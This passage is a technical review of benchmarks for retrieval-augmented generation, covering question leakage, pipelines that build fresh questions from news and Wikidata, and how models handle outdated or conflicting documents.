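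An isolated corpus, such as the fixed library of BrowseComp-Plus, prevents leaks as long as its builders keep copies of the test out of it. Limiting an agent to trusted sources is not enough. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that searches curated collections, and found no leaks on 100 MedQA questions but leaks on most of 100 PubMedQA questions, which come from the medical abstracts Valyu searches. (The paper gives the rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another.) A high rate of this kind is not necessarily a fault, since finding a question's source article may be what a RAG benchmark is supposed to test.

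A maintainer can also keep the answers private and score submissions on a server, but anyone who solves a question can still post their own answer online. Keeping the answers private doesn't help if the questions come from an old exam whose answers are already online. It also makes mistakes in the reference answers harder for outsiders to find.

New questions, like those in *LiveBrowseComp*, have no copies online at first. Questions about future events offer stronger protection, because nobody can post an outcome before it happens. But researchers can't score the answers until then.

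### When a new question loses its protection

A searching system can answer a new question only if the necessary facts are already online. At first, no web page connects the question to its answer, so the system may need to find several documents and combine them. Once somebody publishes the question and answer together, the system can search for the question's wording and copy the answer, so a question that once needed five searches may need only one.

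Publishing a question without its answer seems to do much less damage. On MedMCQA, Tongyi Deep Research scored only 62% on the 115 questions where it found the wording or source but no answer. Those questions may have been harder, so the low score doesn't prove that such pages are harmless. They can also lead to the answer, since on four of the benchmarks, an agent that had found a question's text was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find an explicit answer at any later step.

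Benchmark makers often publish the questions and answers together themselves, when they release the dataset or print examples in a paper. They could delay this by releasing the questions first and the answers only after testing has finished. Once the answers are public, the questions can still test systems that search a clean, isolated corpus, but a high score on the live web may come from copying.

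## How are new questions generated from a changing source?

New questions protect a benchmark only for a while, so it needs a continuing supply. People wrote the questions in LiveBrowseComp by hand, and SeedRG makes old questions unfamiliar by inventing names. Automated pipelines instead extract new information from a changing source and turn it into questions. DRAGOn starts from Russian news, LiveSearchBench from Wikidata and OKBench from English-language news. These pipelines differ most in how they identify new facts.

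### DRAGOn: facts that Wikidata lacks

Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGOn*, describe a way to build a benchmark from any collection of documents that keeps growing, and they apply it to eleven Russian news sites. The pipeline works as follows:

1. Programs crawl the sites every day, and a scheduled job passes on only the text that the previous release lacked. If the crawl contains several versions of an article at the same address, the pipeline keeps the latest.
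2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracts facts from the articles as triples of subject, relation and object. One of them is (Morty Smith, voice, Keisuke Chiba).
3. The software looks up each name in the Russian part of Wikidata and keeps the five closest matches. The same model then picks the right one from the context, so that two spellings of a name don't become two people.
4. The software discards every triple that exactly matches a fact in Wikidata, on the theory that the remaining facts are more likely to be new.
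5. It searches the remaining triples for four patterns, and a language model turns each pattern it finds into a question and an answer.

The Morty triple becomes "Who voiced Morty Smith?", which is the simplest of the four types:

| Type | Facts | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One fact | Who voiced Morty Smith? | Keisuke Chiba |
| Set | Ryan Otter composed music for "Method" and for "Trigger" | What projects has Ryan Otter composed music for? | Trigger, Method |
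| Multi-hop | The carmaker FAW comes from China, and FAW sold 2,139 cars in 2023 | In which country is the company located that sold 2139 cars in 2023? | China |
| Conditional | Roman Miroshnichenko performed at M-bar and met with Dmitry Dibrov | Who performed at M-bar and met with Dmitry Dibrov? | Roman Miroshnichenko |

The questions then go through several filters. One model rejects ungrammatical questions, and another program rejects those without a named person, place or organisation. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, then try to answer each question without the article, and the pipeline drops the ones they get right. The pipeline also compares the question and answer with the original triples, letter by letter, to make sure the names appear where they should. In a multi-hop question, the linking name (here FAW) must not appear.

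The last filter is an LLM judge, POLLUX 7B, which rates each pair on eight criteria, such as whether the answer is correct and whether a reader needs the article to answer. The pipeline then keeps 150 of the passing questions of each type, or 600 in total.

Chernogorskii and colleagues checked the judge by having people rate 532 examples on the same criteria. People accepted 85% to 99% of the examples that the judge accepted, depending on the criterion. The judge was much stricter than people on some criteria and accepted only 52% of the questions that people found natural. This matters little because the pipeline produces far more questions than it needs. But these figures don't show how much the filter improves the set. If most of the candidates were already good, people would have accepted most of them without any filter.

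Three annotators rated finished questions from the April, May and June versions, and their majority votes approved 92% to 96% of the answers as correct. However, only 76% to 80% of the answers were the sole plausible one in the article. So for at least one question in five, a system could give a plausible answer that differs from the reference.

The Morty question has a similar fault, which shows up when facts from outside the article are considered. Chiba voiced Morty in a Japanese spin-off of the American cartoon *Rick and Morty*. The question doesn't mention the spin-off, so Justin Roiland, who voiced Morty in the original for years, would be an equally good answer.

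### Public questions, private answers

Each DRAGOn release has four files. The articles and questions are public, while the reference answers and a table linking the public document numbers to the internal ones stay private. A developer runs a system on the public files and submits its answers and the numbers of the documents it retrieved. A server scores the submission, and an administrator approves it before it goes on the leaderboard. A practice set for debugging has all four files public, but the maintainers don't update it regularly.

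Every score belongs to a numbered release, and the leaderboard can show one release or combine the recent ones.

Chernogorskii and colleagues tested four retrievers with six generators, giving each generator the five best-matching passages. The table shows four of the generators. The judge score averages criteria such as correctness, completeness and relevance, so it is not an accuracy score.

| Retriever | Relevant document found | Ruadapt Qwen 32B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
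|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRIDA | 93.2% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| mE5 Large | 94.9% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| E5 Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 96.0% | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Ruadapt Qwen, a model adapted to Russian, ranks first among the generators with every retriever, and Qwen 2.5 7B always ranks last. Qwen3 and Gemma change places depending on the retriever, although the paper states that the ranking stays the same.

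The choice of retriever matters more on this benchmark than the share of documents found suggests. In the second column, which gives that share, the best retriever leads the worst by only 2.8 points, while the judge scores differ by 0.07 to 0.10. One likely reason is that the second column gives full credit for finding a relevant document, but set and multi-hop questions can need facts from several articles, and a better retriever may bring back more of them.

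### LiveSearchBench: the difference between two snapshots

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LiveSearchBench*, skip the news and start from Wikidata, which already stores facts as triples (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. They take two snapshots, an older one G₀ and a newer one G₁, and define the added facts as

Δ⁺ = {t : t ∈ G₁ and t ∉ G₀}

and the changed facts as

Δ° = {(s, r, o₁) ∈ G₀, (s, r, o₂) ∈ G₁ : o₁ ≠ o₂}

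Taken literally, the second formula also counts facts that have not changed. If both snapshots list Real Madrid and Juventus among a footballer's clubs, Real Madrid in the old snapshot and Juventus in the new one satisfy the formula. The program outline in the paper's appendix uses only the first formula, which is enough because a fact with a new object is itself a triple that the older snapshot lacks.

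The software first removes triples that make poor questions, such as those about images, official websites and pronunciation recordings. It also removes things with ambiguous names and statements that Wikidata's editors have marked as deprecated. A template then turns a triple into a question. In one of the paper's examples, (ICLR2026, country, Brazil), about a machine-learning conference, becomes "In which country will the ICLR2026 conference be held?"

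Before accepting the question, the software writes it as a query in SPARQL, the language for searching Wikidata, and runs it on the newer snapshot. It keeps the question only if the query returns exactly one answer. The same check applies at all three levels of difficulty:

- **Level 1** uses a single fact, as in the conference question.
- **Level 2** combines conditions until only one answer is left. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of things that satisfy two conditions, the software requires |S₁ ∩ S₂| = 1. The example is "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?" (Cristiano Ronaldo).
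- **Level 3** makes a condition vaguer and adds another step. "Al Nassr" becomes "a Saudi Arabian club", so the system must also work out which clubs are Saudi.

The query is a stronger guarantee of a unique answer than DRAGOn's LLM judge, which can overlook a second answer in an article. But it only proves that the answer is unique in Wikidata. The query would miss a second player who fits the description if one of his clubs hadn't been entered there.

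### Why did accuracy with retrieval fall too?

The pipeline can also run on old snapshots, so Zhou and colleagues compared facts that models had probably seen with facts that they probably hadn't. They generated one batch of questions from changes to Wikidata between September and December 2021 and another from changes between May and August 2025. Each batch has 150 questions at Level 1, 100 at Level 2 and 50 at Level 3. Five PhD researchers reviewed all 600 questions.

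The systems searched Google and received at most three passages per search. The table gives the share of exact matches with the reference answer, averaged over the three levels.

| Model | No documents, 2021 | No documents, 2025 | Standard RAG, 2021 | Standard RAG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.7% | 2.8% | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.0% | 6.1% | 40.3% | 22.4% |
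| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.9% | 7.0% | 52.8% | 26.6% |

Closed-book accuracy fell as expected. Accuracy with retrieval fell too, by about half, only partly because the models knew fewer answers from memory. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the share q of questions unknown to the model that the system answered through retrieval was 40% on the 2021 batch and 21% on the 2025 batch. If q had stayed at 40%, accuracy with retrieval would have dropped from 52.8% to about 44.5%. It dropped to 26.6%, so memory accounts for about 8 of the 26 points. The two smaller Qwen models show much the same pattern, but Llama's q hardly changed (12% and 10%).

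On the project's website, Zhou and colleagues report that retrieval improved scores by 138% on the 2021 batch and 308% on the 2025 batch, and they conclude in the paper that new facts make retrieval's advantage much larger. Those percentages are relative to the closed-book score, which was tiny in 2025. Standard RAG raised the four models' scores by an average of 22.6 points on the 2021 batch and 14.8 points on the 2025 batch, even though the newer facts left more room for improvement.

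New facts may be harder to find. By the time of the tests, people had had almost four years to write online about the 2021 facts and only months to write about the others. The larger models' results support this explanation. On the 2025 batch, scores across methods averaged 18.8% on Level 1 questions and 21.0% on Level 2 questions, which were supposed to be harder. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a Level 1 question often concerns one obscure new item with few pages about it, while the extra conditions at Level 2 give the search engine more information to use. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a newsletter report, describes the same weakness in a study by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, where six models with web search were tested on daily news and were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

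Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two batches may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to age. Answer drift is an unlikely cause, since it should have lowered scores on the older batch, whose reference answers date from 2021.

The final version, *An Automated Pipeline for Provably Retrieval-Dependent Benchmark Construction over Dynamic Knowledge*, appeared at ICML in 2026. It has 1,000 questions and adds frontier models, which addresses the first tests' reliance on small, ageing ones. It also tests models with the correct evidence supplied directly and with Wikidata itself as the corpus. The main problem on single-fact questions was that retrieval did not cover the fact, but models also failed on questions with several conditions even when they had the evidence. A lower score on a fresh batch can therefore come from the search engine's index or the model's reasoning, as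 well as from what the model has memorised.

### OKBench: one day's news for about four dollars

Li and colleagues draw new facts from the last 24 hours of news. Their software collects articles from 29 outlets, including the BBC, Reuters and TechCrunch, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article. One question from February 2025 asks which hospital admitted Pope Francis with a respiratory infection on 14 February. The answer is Gemelli Hospital, and the wrong options include St. Peter's Hospital and the Apostolic Palace Clinic. Li and colleagues prompt the model to write plausible wrong options like these and to include an explicit date in questions about current situations, because the answer could otherwise be different a week later.

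GPT-4.1 then checks each question using a second prompt. The question must make sense without the article, name people and organisations in full, and give clear dates. The software discards questions that fail. This check cannot catch a wrong answer because the prompt doesn't include the article. The check also doesn't test whether the fact is new.

Each OKBench release then gets a signature that records the model version, its settings, the time of generation and a random code. Anyone can run the pipeline, so the same day could have many different question sets, and two scores are comparable only if their signatures match.

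In the run of 22 March 2025, writing 2,350 questions cost $2.48 and checking them cost $1.73. The total was about $4.21, or less than a fifth of a cent per question. The paper gives 2,350 as both the number of raw questions and the size of the finished set, so it is unclear how many the check removed.

People then examined samples in two separate studies. In the first, four annotators rated 60 questions each, covering 200 different questions, 40 of which were rated by two people. They judged 92% of the questions clear, the figure given in the main text. Only 66% passed when questions also had to be fresh, meaning that nobody could have answered them before that day's news. Li and colleagues report that result in an appendix, where they argue that clarity is the better measure because freshness is so hard to judge. The ratings support their point about difficulty. One annotator rejected 4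 of 60 questions as not fresh and another rejected 26, and among the 40 questions rated twice, both annotators rejected the same question for this reason only twice.

The second study tested whether the answers were correct. Four annotators each answered 25 questions after reading the articles, and all 100 of their answers matched the reference. They judged that the article exactly supported the reference answer in 88 cases. One annotator raised all 12 objections and later attributed them to uncertainty about an article's date. The answers are probably correct, though 100 questions from about 20 articles is a small sample for a pipeline that generates 2,000 questions a day.

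Before reading the articles, the same annotators got only 10 of the 100 questions right, and Li and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge is not enough to answer them. That may be true for people, especially since the form let them choose "I do not know", but it isn't true for models. On the March set, GPT-4o scored 60.0% with no documents, compared with 96.6% when given the source article.

The next table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B when given passages from one day's news. The retrieval results are very high. For comparison, the model scored 30.9% without documents and 94.8% with the source article. ColBERT v2 is a retriever that compares texts word by word using vectors.

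| Retriever | 1 passage | 3 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 90.5% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| ColBERT v2 | 80.1% | 86.1% | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| DPR | 66.3% | 77.7% | 81.3% | 84.2% |

With three passages retrieved by BM25, the score is already within 1.3 points of the score with the source article. That leaves a better retriever little room to score higher, even though the facts are only a day old. Questions that reuse the articles' wording probably help BM25, which searches by keyword. Its lead over DPR depends heavily on the number of passages, falling from 24 points with one passage to 8 with ten.

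### Keeping the question and looking up the answer again

A pipeline can also update the answers without changing the wording of the questions. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) stores a SPARQL query with each of 6,172 questions about the present, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo currently plays for. Rerunning the query returns whatever Wikidata now lists. For a two-step question about the head coach of that team, the query first finds the team and then its coach, either of which may have changed.

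The questions come from templates with a slot for a name, and about half of them ask about the previous team, employer or office-holder. Meem and colleagues published answers for December 2021 and December 2023 and checked a random 1,000 by hand. They warn that Wikidata sometimes lags behind events. Regenerating the answers during such a lag puts a new date on an outdated answer, so a system that finds the correct one is marked wrong.

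GPT-3.5 got 11.7% of the single-step questions right without documents and 15.5% with retrieval. On two-step questions, retrieval lowered its score from 9.3% to 7.6%. The scores with retrieval were very low largely because the top five passages contained the needed evidence for only 19% of the single-step questions and 15% of the two-step ones.

Updating the answers made little difference to these scores. Meem and colleagues also graded the system's answers, based on pages from January 2024, against the reference answers from 2021. GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 14.8% on single-step questions, compared with 15.5% against the updated answers, and 7.9% on two-step questions, compared with 7.6%. They explain that some answers had stayed the same over the two years. The system apparently earned most of its points on those, so its score is a poor measure of whether it can find a fact that has changed.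 It would help to report results separately for questions whose answers changed, as Lewis and colleagues did with the 82 leaders.

*DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) combines new questions with dated answers. Its software reads Wikipedia's daily revision logs, filters the changes, generates and checks questions, and extracts the answers. It adds questions weekly and can supply the answer for any date. A grader could use these dated answers to tell an outdated answer from an invented one. In tests with web search, Cheng and Dou found that reranking the search results was critical. This makes sense for facts that change often, because many pages with older answers will match the question just as well as current pages.

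### A new entry is not always a new fact

All of these pipelines detect when a fact enters a source, but they cannot directly determine when it became true or when a model could first have learned it. The papers' examples include many old facts.

| Pipeline | A fact counts as new if | How an old fact gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGOn | Wikidata has no exact match for it | Wikidata has a gap or uses different words | FAW is a Chinese company |
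| LiveSearchBench | Only the newer snapshot contains it | An editor enters an old fact late | Ronaldo has played for Al Nassr |
| OKBench | An article from the last 24 hours mentions it | News stories repeat background | George Foreman's date of birth |

Wikidata almost certainly records that FAW is Chinese. DRAGOn's software probably kept the triple because it removes only exact matches, and Wikidata may label the relation "country" instead of "country of origin". Ronaldo joined Al Nassr around the end of 2022, outside both of LiveSearchBench's windows. The question about him may only illustrate the format, but a late edit to Wikidata could produce a similar one. Foreman, a boxer, died on 21 March 2025, and the obituaries that OKBench's software collected the next day included his date of birth. Even the question about the pope's hospital is easier than it looks, because Gemelli Hospital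 had treated popes for decades.

Edits to old facts are common. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) examined changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024, using about 10,000 questions whose facts had dates. The changes clustered around recent events, but many concerned facts older than the edit. *Carpe Diem* (2023) similarly divides Wikipedia's monthly changes into recent news, additions or corrections to existing information, and grammatical corrections. DailyQA's filter would have to separate recent news from additions and corrections, but adding a missing fact about 1990 looks much the same in the revision log as adding yesterday's election result. For news, the best figure is from OKBench, whose annotators marked about 24% of the questions they rated as "not fresh".

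A stricter method selects facts by the date they became true. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *AntiLeakBench* that newly collected data can contain older knowledge. Wikidata gives start dates for many facts, such as when Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami, and *AntiLeakBench* uses only facts that began after a model's training data ended. It then searches the history of the relevant Wikipedia page for a version saved after that date, and uses that version as the supporting document if its summary names both Messi and the club.

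This excludes most old facts, but it also excludes every fact without a start date. It can still admit facts that people announced in advance. For example, the 2026 conference in Brazil took place that year, but its location was already public in 2025.

LiveSearchBench uses software to check each finished query against the newer snapshot. The same software could also run the query on the older snapshot and drop the question if it returns the same single answer, because the question then doesn't depend on the new fact. This test would matter most at Levels 2 and 3, where the conditions added to a new fact may be enough to identify the answer without it. The human checkers of LiveBrowseComp applied a similar test with older web pages.

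None of these tests proves that a question requires retrieval, despite the word "provably" in the title of LiveSearchBench's final version. A query can prove that Wikidata has only one answer, or that it lacked the fact at an earlier date, but a particular model may still know or guess the answer. Checking that requires a closed-book test of that model.

### Small models make weak filters

DRAGOn includes a closed-book test, but it uses two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models know more, so they may still answer many of the questions that pass it.

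OKBench's results give an idea of the size of this problem. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.9% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.3 70B answered 57.2%. If a pipeline removed every question the smaller model got right, the larger model would still have answered at least 38% of the remaining questions correctly. Some of those answers would be lucky guesses among four options, so the share the larger model really knew would be lower.

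The gap can be wider for questions without answer options. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells software for testing AI systems, tested four models without search on 1,329 questions about current events. GLM-5.2 answered 2.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra answered 50.7%. If a benchmark maker had filtered these questions with GLM, nearly all would have passed, and Terra could have answered about half of those from memory. Part of the difference may come from how often the models guess, and later training data will cover more recent events whatever the model's size. Both are reasons to filter with the strongest and newest model available, and to publish closed-book scores for every system on the leaderboard. Chernogorskii and colleagues' published results for DRAGOn all use retrieval, so they don't show how much the larger generators could have answered without it.

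Another problem is that filtering questions with a model puts that model at a disadvantage if it is then evaluated on them. Qwen 2.5 7B helped to filter DRAGOn's questions and then came last among the six generators compared. The filter had removed questions that Qwen could answer from memory, but not those that only the other generators could. Qwen was also the smallest of the six and might have come last anyway, but the filtering makes the size of its deficit unreliable.

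### Questions nobody would ask

A person who wants to know where FAW comes from would ask about FAW by name rather than describe it by its sales of 2,139 cars. The question about M-bar and Dmitry Dibrov combines two facts only because they involve the same person.

DRAGOn's annotators approved 96% to 98% of the questions as natural. The Russian rating form explains the high figure, because annotators saw the article and judged whether a living person could ask such a question about the text. Users of a RAG system search because they have not read the article. A better test would have annotators judge whether someone would want to know the answer before reading it.

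Templates also limit the kinds of question a benchmark can contain. A single triple can supply a name, a place or a number, but it can't explain why a company closed a factory or how two accounts of an accident differ. OKBench's prompt also requires each answer to be a specific name, place, date or number from the article, although GPT-4.1 sometimes generates a question about a reason instead. PAT-Questions covers a small set of relations, such as sports teams and employers, for which Wikidata has dated entries. A system could do well on thousands of such questions and still be poor at explaining or comparing.

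The mix of question types is arbitrary too. DRAGOn keeps equal numbers of its four types because that is convenient. LiveSearchBench gives its 50 Level 3 questions the same weight in the average as its 150 Level 1 questions. If two systems have different strengths, these choices can determine which one ranks higher.

LiveSearchBench builds its questions from the labels in Wikidata triples, without using the pages that a system will later find, so they are less likely than questions written from articles to copy a page's wording. This should make the benchmark fairer to retrievers that search by meaning, though the names in a question will usually still match those on the page.

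The pipelines choose topics based on what has changed rather than what people ask, so better wording alone won't make the questions realistic. *ChronoPlay* (2026), a framework for benchmarks about video games, therefore explicitly requires questions to be realistic to players. The maintainer of a general news benchmark could compare the generated questions with a sample of real searches from the same week. If systems rank differently on the two sets, the pipeline is producing fresh questions of the wrong kind.

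## How do RAG systems cope when old and new documents coexist?

A system that finds a new document may still have to choose between it and the document it replaced. A clean snapshot can't test this choice because it contains only one version of each document. A corpus that grows, like OKBench's ten-day news window, may contain superseded articles, but nobody has labelled them.

Suppose a shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60 and leaves both versions of the policy in its document collection. A customer then asks how long they have to return a coat. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that after an amendment like this, a question is almost equally similar to both versions, so a retriever that uses only similarity can't identify the current one.

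The customer may get the wrong answer because the retriever returned only the old policy (a retrieval failure) or because it returned both policies and the generator chose the old one (a preference failure).

### Retrieving the wrong version

Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, give an extreme example of retrieval failure in software documentation, where users often need an old version. They asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The setting first appeared in version 2.1, so the correct answer is that 2.0 doesn't have it. The retriever ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because the pages for later versions describe the setting and so match the question better.

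In tests on software documentation and amended British laws, restricting the search to the right version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points. Labeling each passage with its version worked about as well as a more elaborate graph of versions (85.5% against 86.1%). But when a question doesn't name a version, as when a customer asks about a shop's policy, the system also has to identify which version is current.

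### HoH: current and outdated answers from Wikipedia

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large benchmark that records an outdated answer alongside each current one. They construct it as follows:

1. Software compares the same article in two monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, starting with those of 1 June and 1 July 2024, and picks out the sentences that changed.
2. Simple rules discard changes that are clearly not factual, such as corrected spelling. A small language model then screens the rest. The researchers trained it on examples from 2,000 sentence pairs that three people had checked, and it recognised factual changes with 96.8% accuracy.
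3. Another language model writes a question about each change. It takes the current answer from the new sentence and the outdated answer from the old one.
4. The software repeats the comparison every month. If a fact changes again, the model adds the new answer and marks the previous one as outdated.

As of its 1 November 2024 snapshot, HoH had 96,124 questions and 219,463 documents. Its mock search engine stores current and earlier versions of the articles, ranks documents with BM25, and can lower the rank of older documents. The next table shows how often the top five results included each kind of document.

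| Ranking | Current document found | Outdated document found |
|---|---|---|
| By words only | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| With older documents ranked lower | 70.2% | 49.5% |

When the search engine ranked documents by words only, the top five must have included both outdated and current documents for at least 75% of the questions. Ranking older documents lower removed many outdated ones, but it also lost the current document for about one question in six, probably because this method favours any recently edited article, including irrelevant ones.

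Ouyang and colleagues tested preference separately by giving three generators a passage with the current answer and up to six others. The prompt included the current date, the date of each document's last edit and an instruction to prioritise the most recent information. A right answer earned 1 point, an admission of not knowing 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

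| Passages added to the current one | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six irrelevant | 88.0 | 80.9 | 70.2 |
| One outdated, five irrelevant, most relevant first | 63.9 | 49.2 | 33.4 |
| The same, newest first | 75.1 | 32.5 | −2.8 |
| The same, oldest first | 51.2 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 24 points. This drop combines a fall in right answers from 92.6% to 79.8% and a rise in wrong answers from 4.6% to 15.9%.

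The order of the passages mattered almost as much. Putting the newest passage first helped the largest model, but with that order Qwen gave more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen did best with the newest passage last, so no single order suited all three models.

All three models date from 2024, and their scores reflect RAG as it was in 2025. The corpus is also more uniform than the web. Its outdated documents are mostly earlier versions of the same articles, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, whereas old information online comes from many sources and in many forms.

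### A publication date is not an expiry date

The models tested in HoH received the date of every document and still gave the old answer fairly often. A date shows when somebody wrote or edited a document, but not whether its content still applies.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this distinction with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a four-decade doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. They took the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then asked them again with only an outdated document.

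When given an outdated document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%, even without being told to trust the document. When told to follow it, they abandoned 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more knowledgeable model, also abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given an outdated document. When the document was current, the open models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

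In another test, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 rule reversals and, for each, kept the old document the same while asking the model to answer as of two dates, one before the rule changed and one after. Changing the date alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 to 50, depending on the format.

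Dates have a weak effect partly because they don't show whether a document has been replaced. A model given a policy dated 2020 and told that the current year is 2026 can't infer that a newer policy exists unless it already has information about the change. Labeling the shop's old policy with its expiry date should therefore help more than adding publication dates to both versions.

### ChronoPlay: changing games and changing players

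HoH tracks changes in facts, but the topics people ask about can also change, and at a different rate. *ChronoPlay* (ICLR 2026) covers both kinds of change for three video games. Patches change a game's content, while players may move from asking whether their computer can run the game to asking how to play it.

The facts come from game wikis and official announcements, and the style of the questions comes from about 108,000 posts in player communities. GPT-4o turns posts into templates and short descriptions of players. To write a question, it fills a template with an invented question and answer, uses these to search the official documents, and writes the final question and answer from what it finds. It then checks the result and tries another template if the quality is too low.

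The benchmark updates in two ways:

- **When the game changes,** GPT-4o lists the characters, items and places in the new announcement. The software removes every question tagged with one of them and generates replacements on the same topics. It adds the announcement to the corpus and keeps the older documents.
- **When players' interests change,** the software detects that recent posts cover a different mix of topics than earlier ones. It then removes questions on fading topics and adds questions on growing ones.

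Matching by name is crude. A patch that changes a sword's price also removes a question about where to find the sword. A patch that makes "all weapons" cheaper might not mention the sword, which would leave an outdated reference answer in place.

The benchmark divides each game's history into phases at the points where players' interests shifted. The table shows recall in the top three results for the best retriever overall, an OpenAI embedding model.

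| Game | Period | Questions | Phases | Lowest recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying Light 2 | January 2022 to July 2025 | 2,000 | 5 | 41.9% | 55.1% |
| Dune: Awakening | June to August 2025 | 3,000 | 6 | 34.3% | 38.1% |
| PUBG Mobile | January 2024 to July 2025 | 1,400 | 7 | 33.8% | 57.7% |

The retriever's largest drop in recall, from 57.7% to 33.8%, came between the third and fourth phases of PUBG Mobile. No game content changed in the fourth phase, but the software replaced 48.2% of the questions because players' interests had shifted. If the retriever did equally well in both phases on the questions that were kept, its recall on the new questions must have been about 50 points lower than on the ones they replaced. So the drop came from the choice of questions, not from a conflict between old and new documents.

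*ChronoPlay*'s corpus contains conflicts between old and new documents, but the benchmark doesn't label the outdated passages, so it can't show how often they misled a system. Its answer scores also call for caution. The reported agreement rates imply that human experts accepted 123 of 150 answers, while the LLM judge accepted only 81. The judge's instructions call for comparing each answer with a reference answer, but the printed prompt includes only the retrieved documents and has no place for a reference answer. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the judge could have accepted an answer copied from an old patch note.

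### TREKBench-Wild: where searching models go wrong

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (October 2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues studied preference failures on the live web. They used TREKBench-Wild, a set of 144 questions about fast-changing facts, with 49 from FreshQA, 31 from InfoDeepSeek (a benchmark for search agents), and 64 from SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed.

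GPT-5.4 did best, with 70.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.6%. GPT-5.4's result depended heavily on the search tool:

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.4 scored lower with three of the four tools than it did from memory. Similarly, when their searches returned nothing useful, the BrowseComp-Plus agents missed questions they could answer from memory.

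Hu and colleagues then traced the errors of the two best models. For each wrong answer, they used this procedure:

1. People check the reference answer and the grading, and set the case aside if either is at fault.
2. Software checks whether the search returned the necessary evidence. If not, an LLM judge decides whether the model wrote a poor query or the search engine failed to find the page.
3. The model answers again using only pages known to contain the evidence. A wrong answer at this point is an interpretation failure.
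4. If that answer is right, the model tries once more with those pages and everything it originally retrieved. A wrong answer now counts as distraction.

Distraction is a broader form of the preference failure in the shop example, since a misleading page can be about the wrong country or competition as well as the wrong year. Failures of interpretation or distraction occurred in 88.9% of the GPT-5.4 cases and all of the Gemini cases. Poor queries or missing pages contributed to 27.8% of the GPT-5.4 cases and 23.1% of the Gemini cases. A case can involve both kinds of failure.

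The samples are small. The published percentages and significance tests are consistent with 18 cases for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini, although the models missed 43 and 51 questions respectively. Hu and colleagues presumably excluded the rest, often because the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was written. SealQA's questions were also chosen for their difficulty, so distraction may be less common in ordinary searches.

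### Is the newest document always right?

Hu and colleagues criticise HoH because a system can answer correctly by always choosing the newest document. This shortcut would also work for the shop's two policies, but it fails when a newer document is about a slightly different question, for example one about the United States instead of the world.

The companion test, TREKBench-Ctrl, uses the same 144 questions with stored documents. The researchers always gave GPT-5.4-mini the pages with the right answer and varied the other material.

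| Other documents supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a similar question | 55.6% |
| The same kinds, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1% |
| The same documents with their web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Adding up to 20 outdated pages lowered the model's score by only about 6 points. In HoH, replacing a single irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered the older models' scores by 13 to 21 points, counting only right answers. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but newer models seem better at ignoring pages that are merely old. They remain vulnerable to outdated pages that look current. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

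### RAGStress: damaging the documents on purpose

The other October study, *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), used artificially damaged documents. It started from the 14,042 test questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Claude 3 Haiku rewrote each question and its answer as a short reference article, then made 12 damaged versions of each article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. This gave 182,546 documents, including the undamaged originals.

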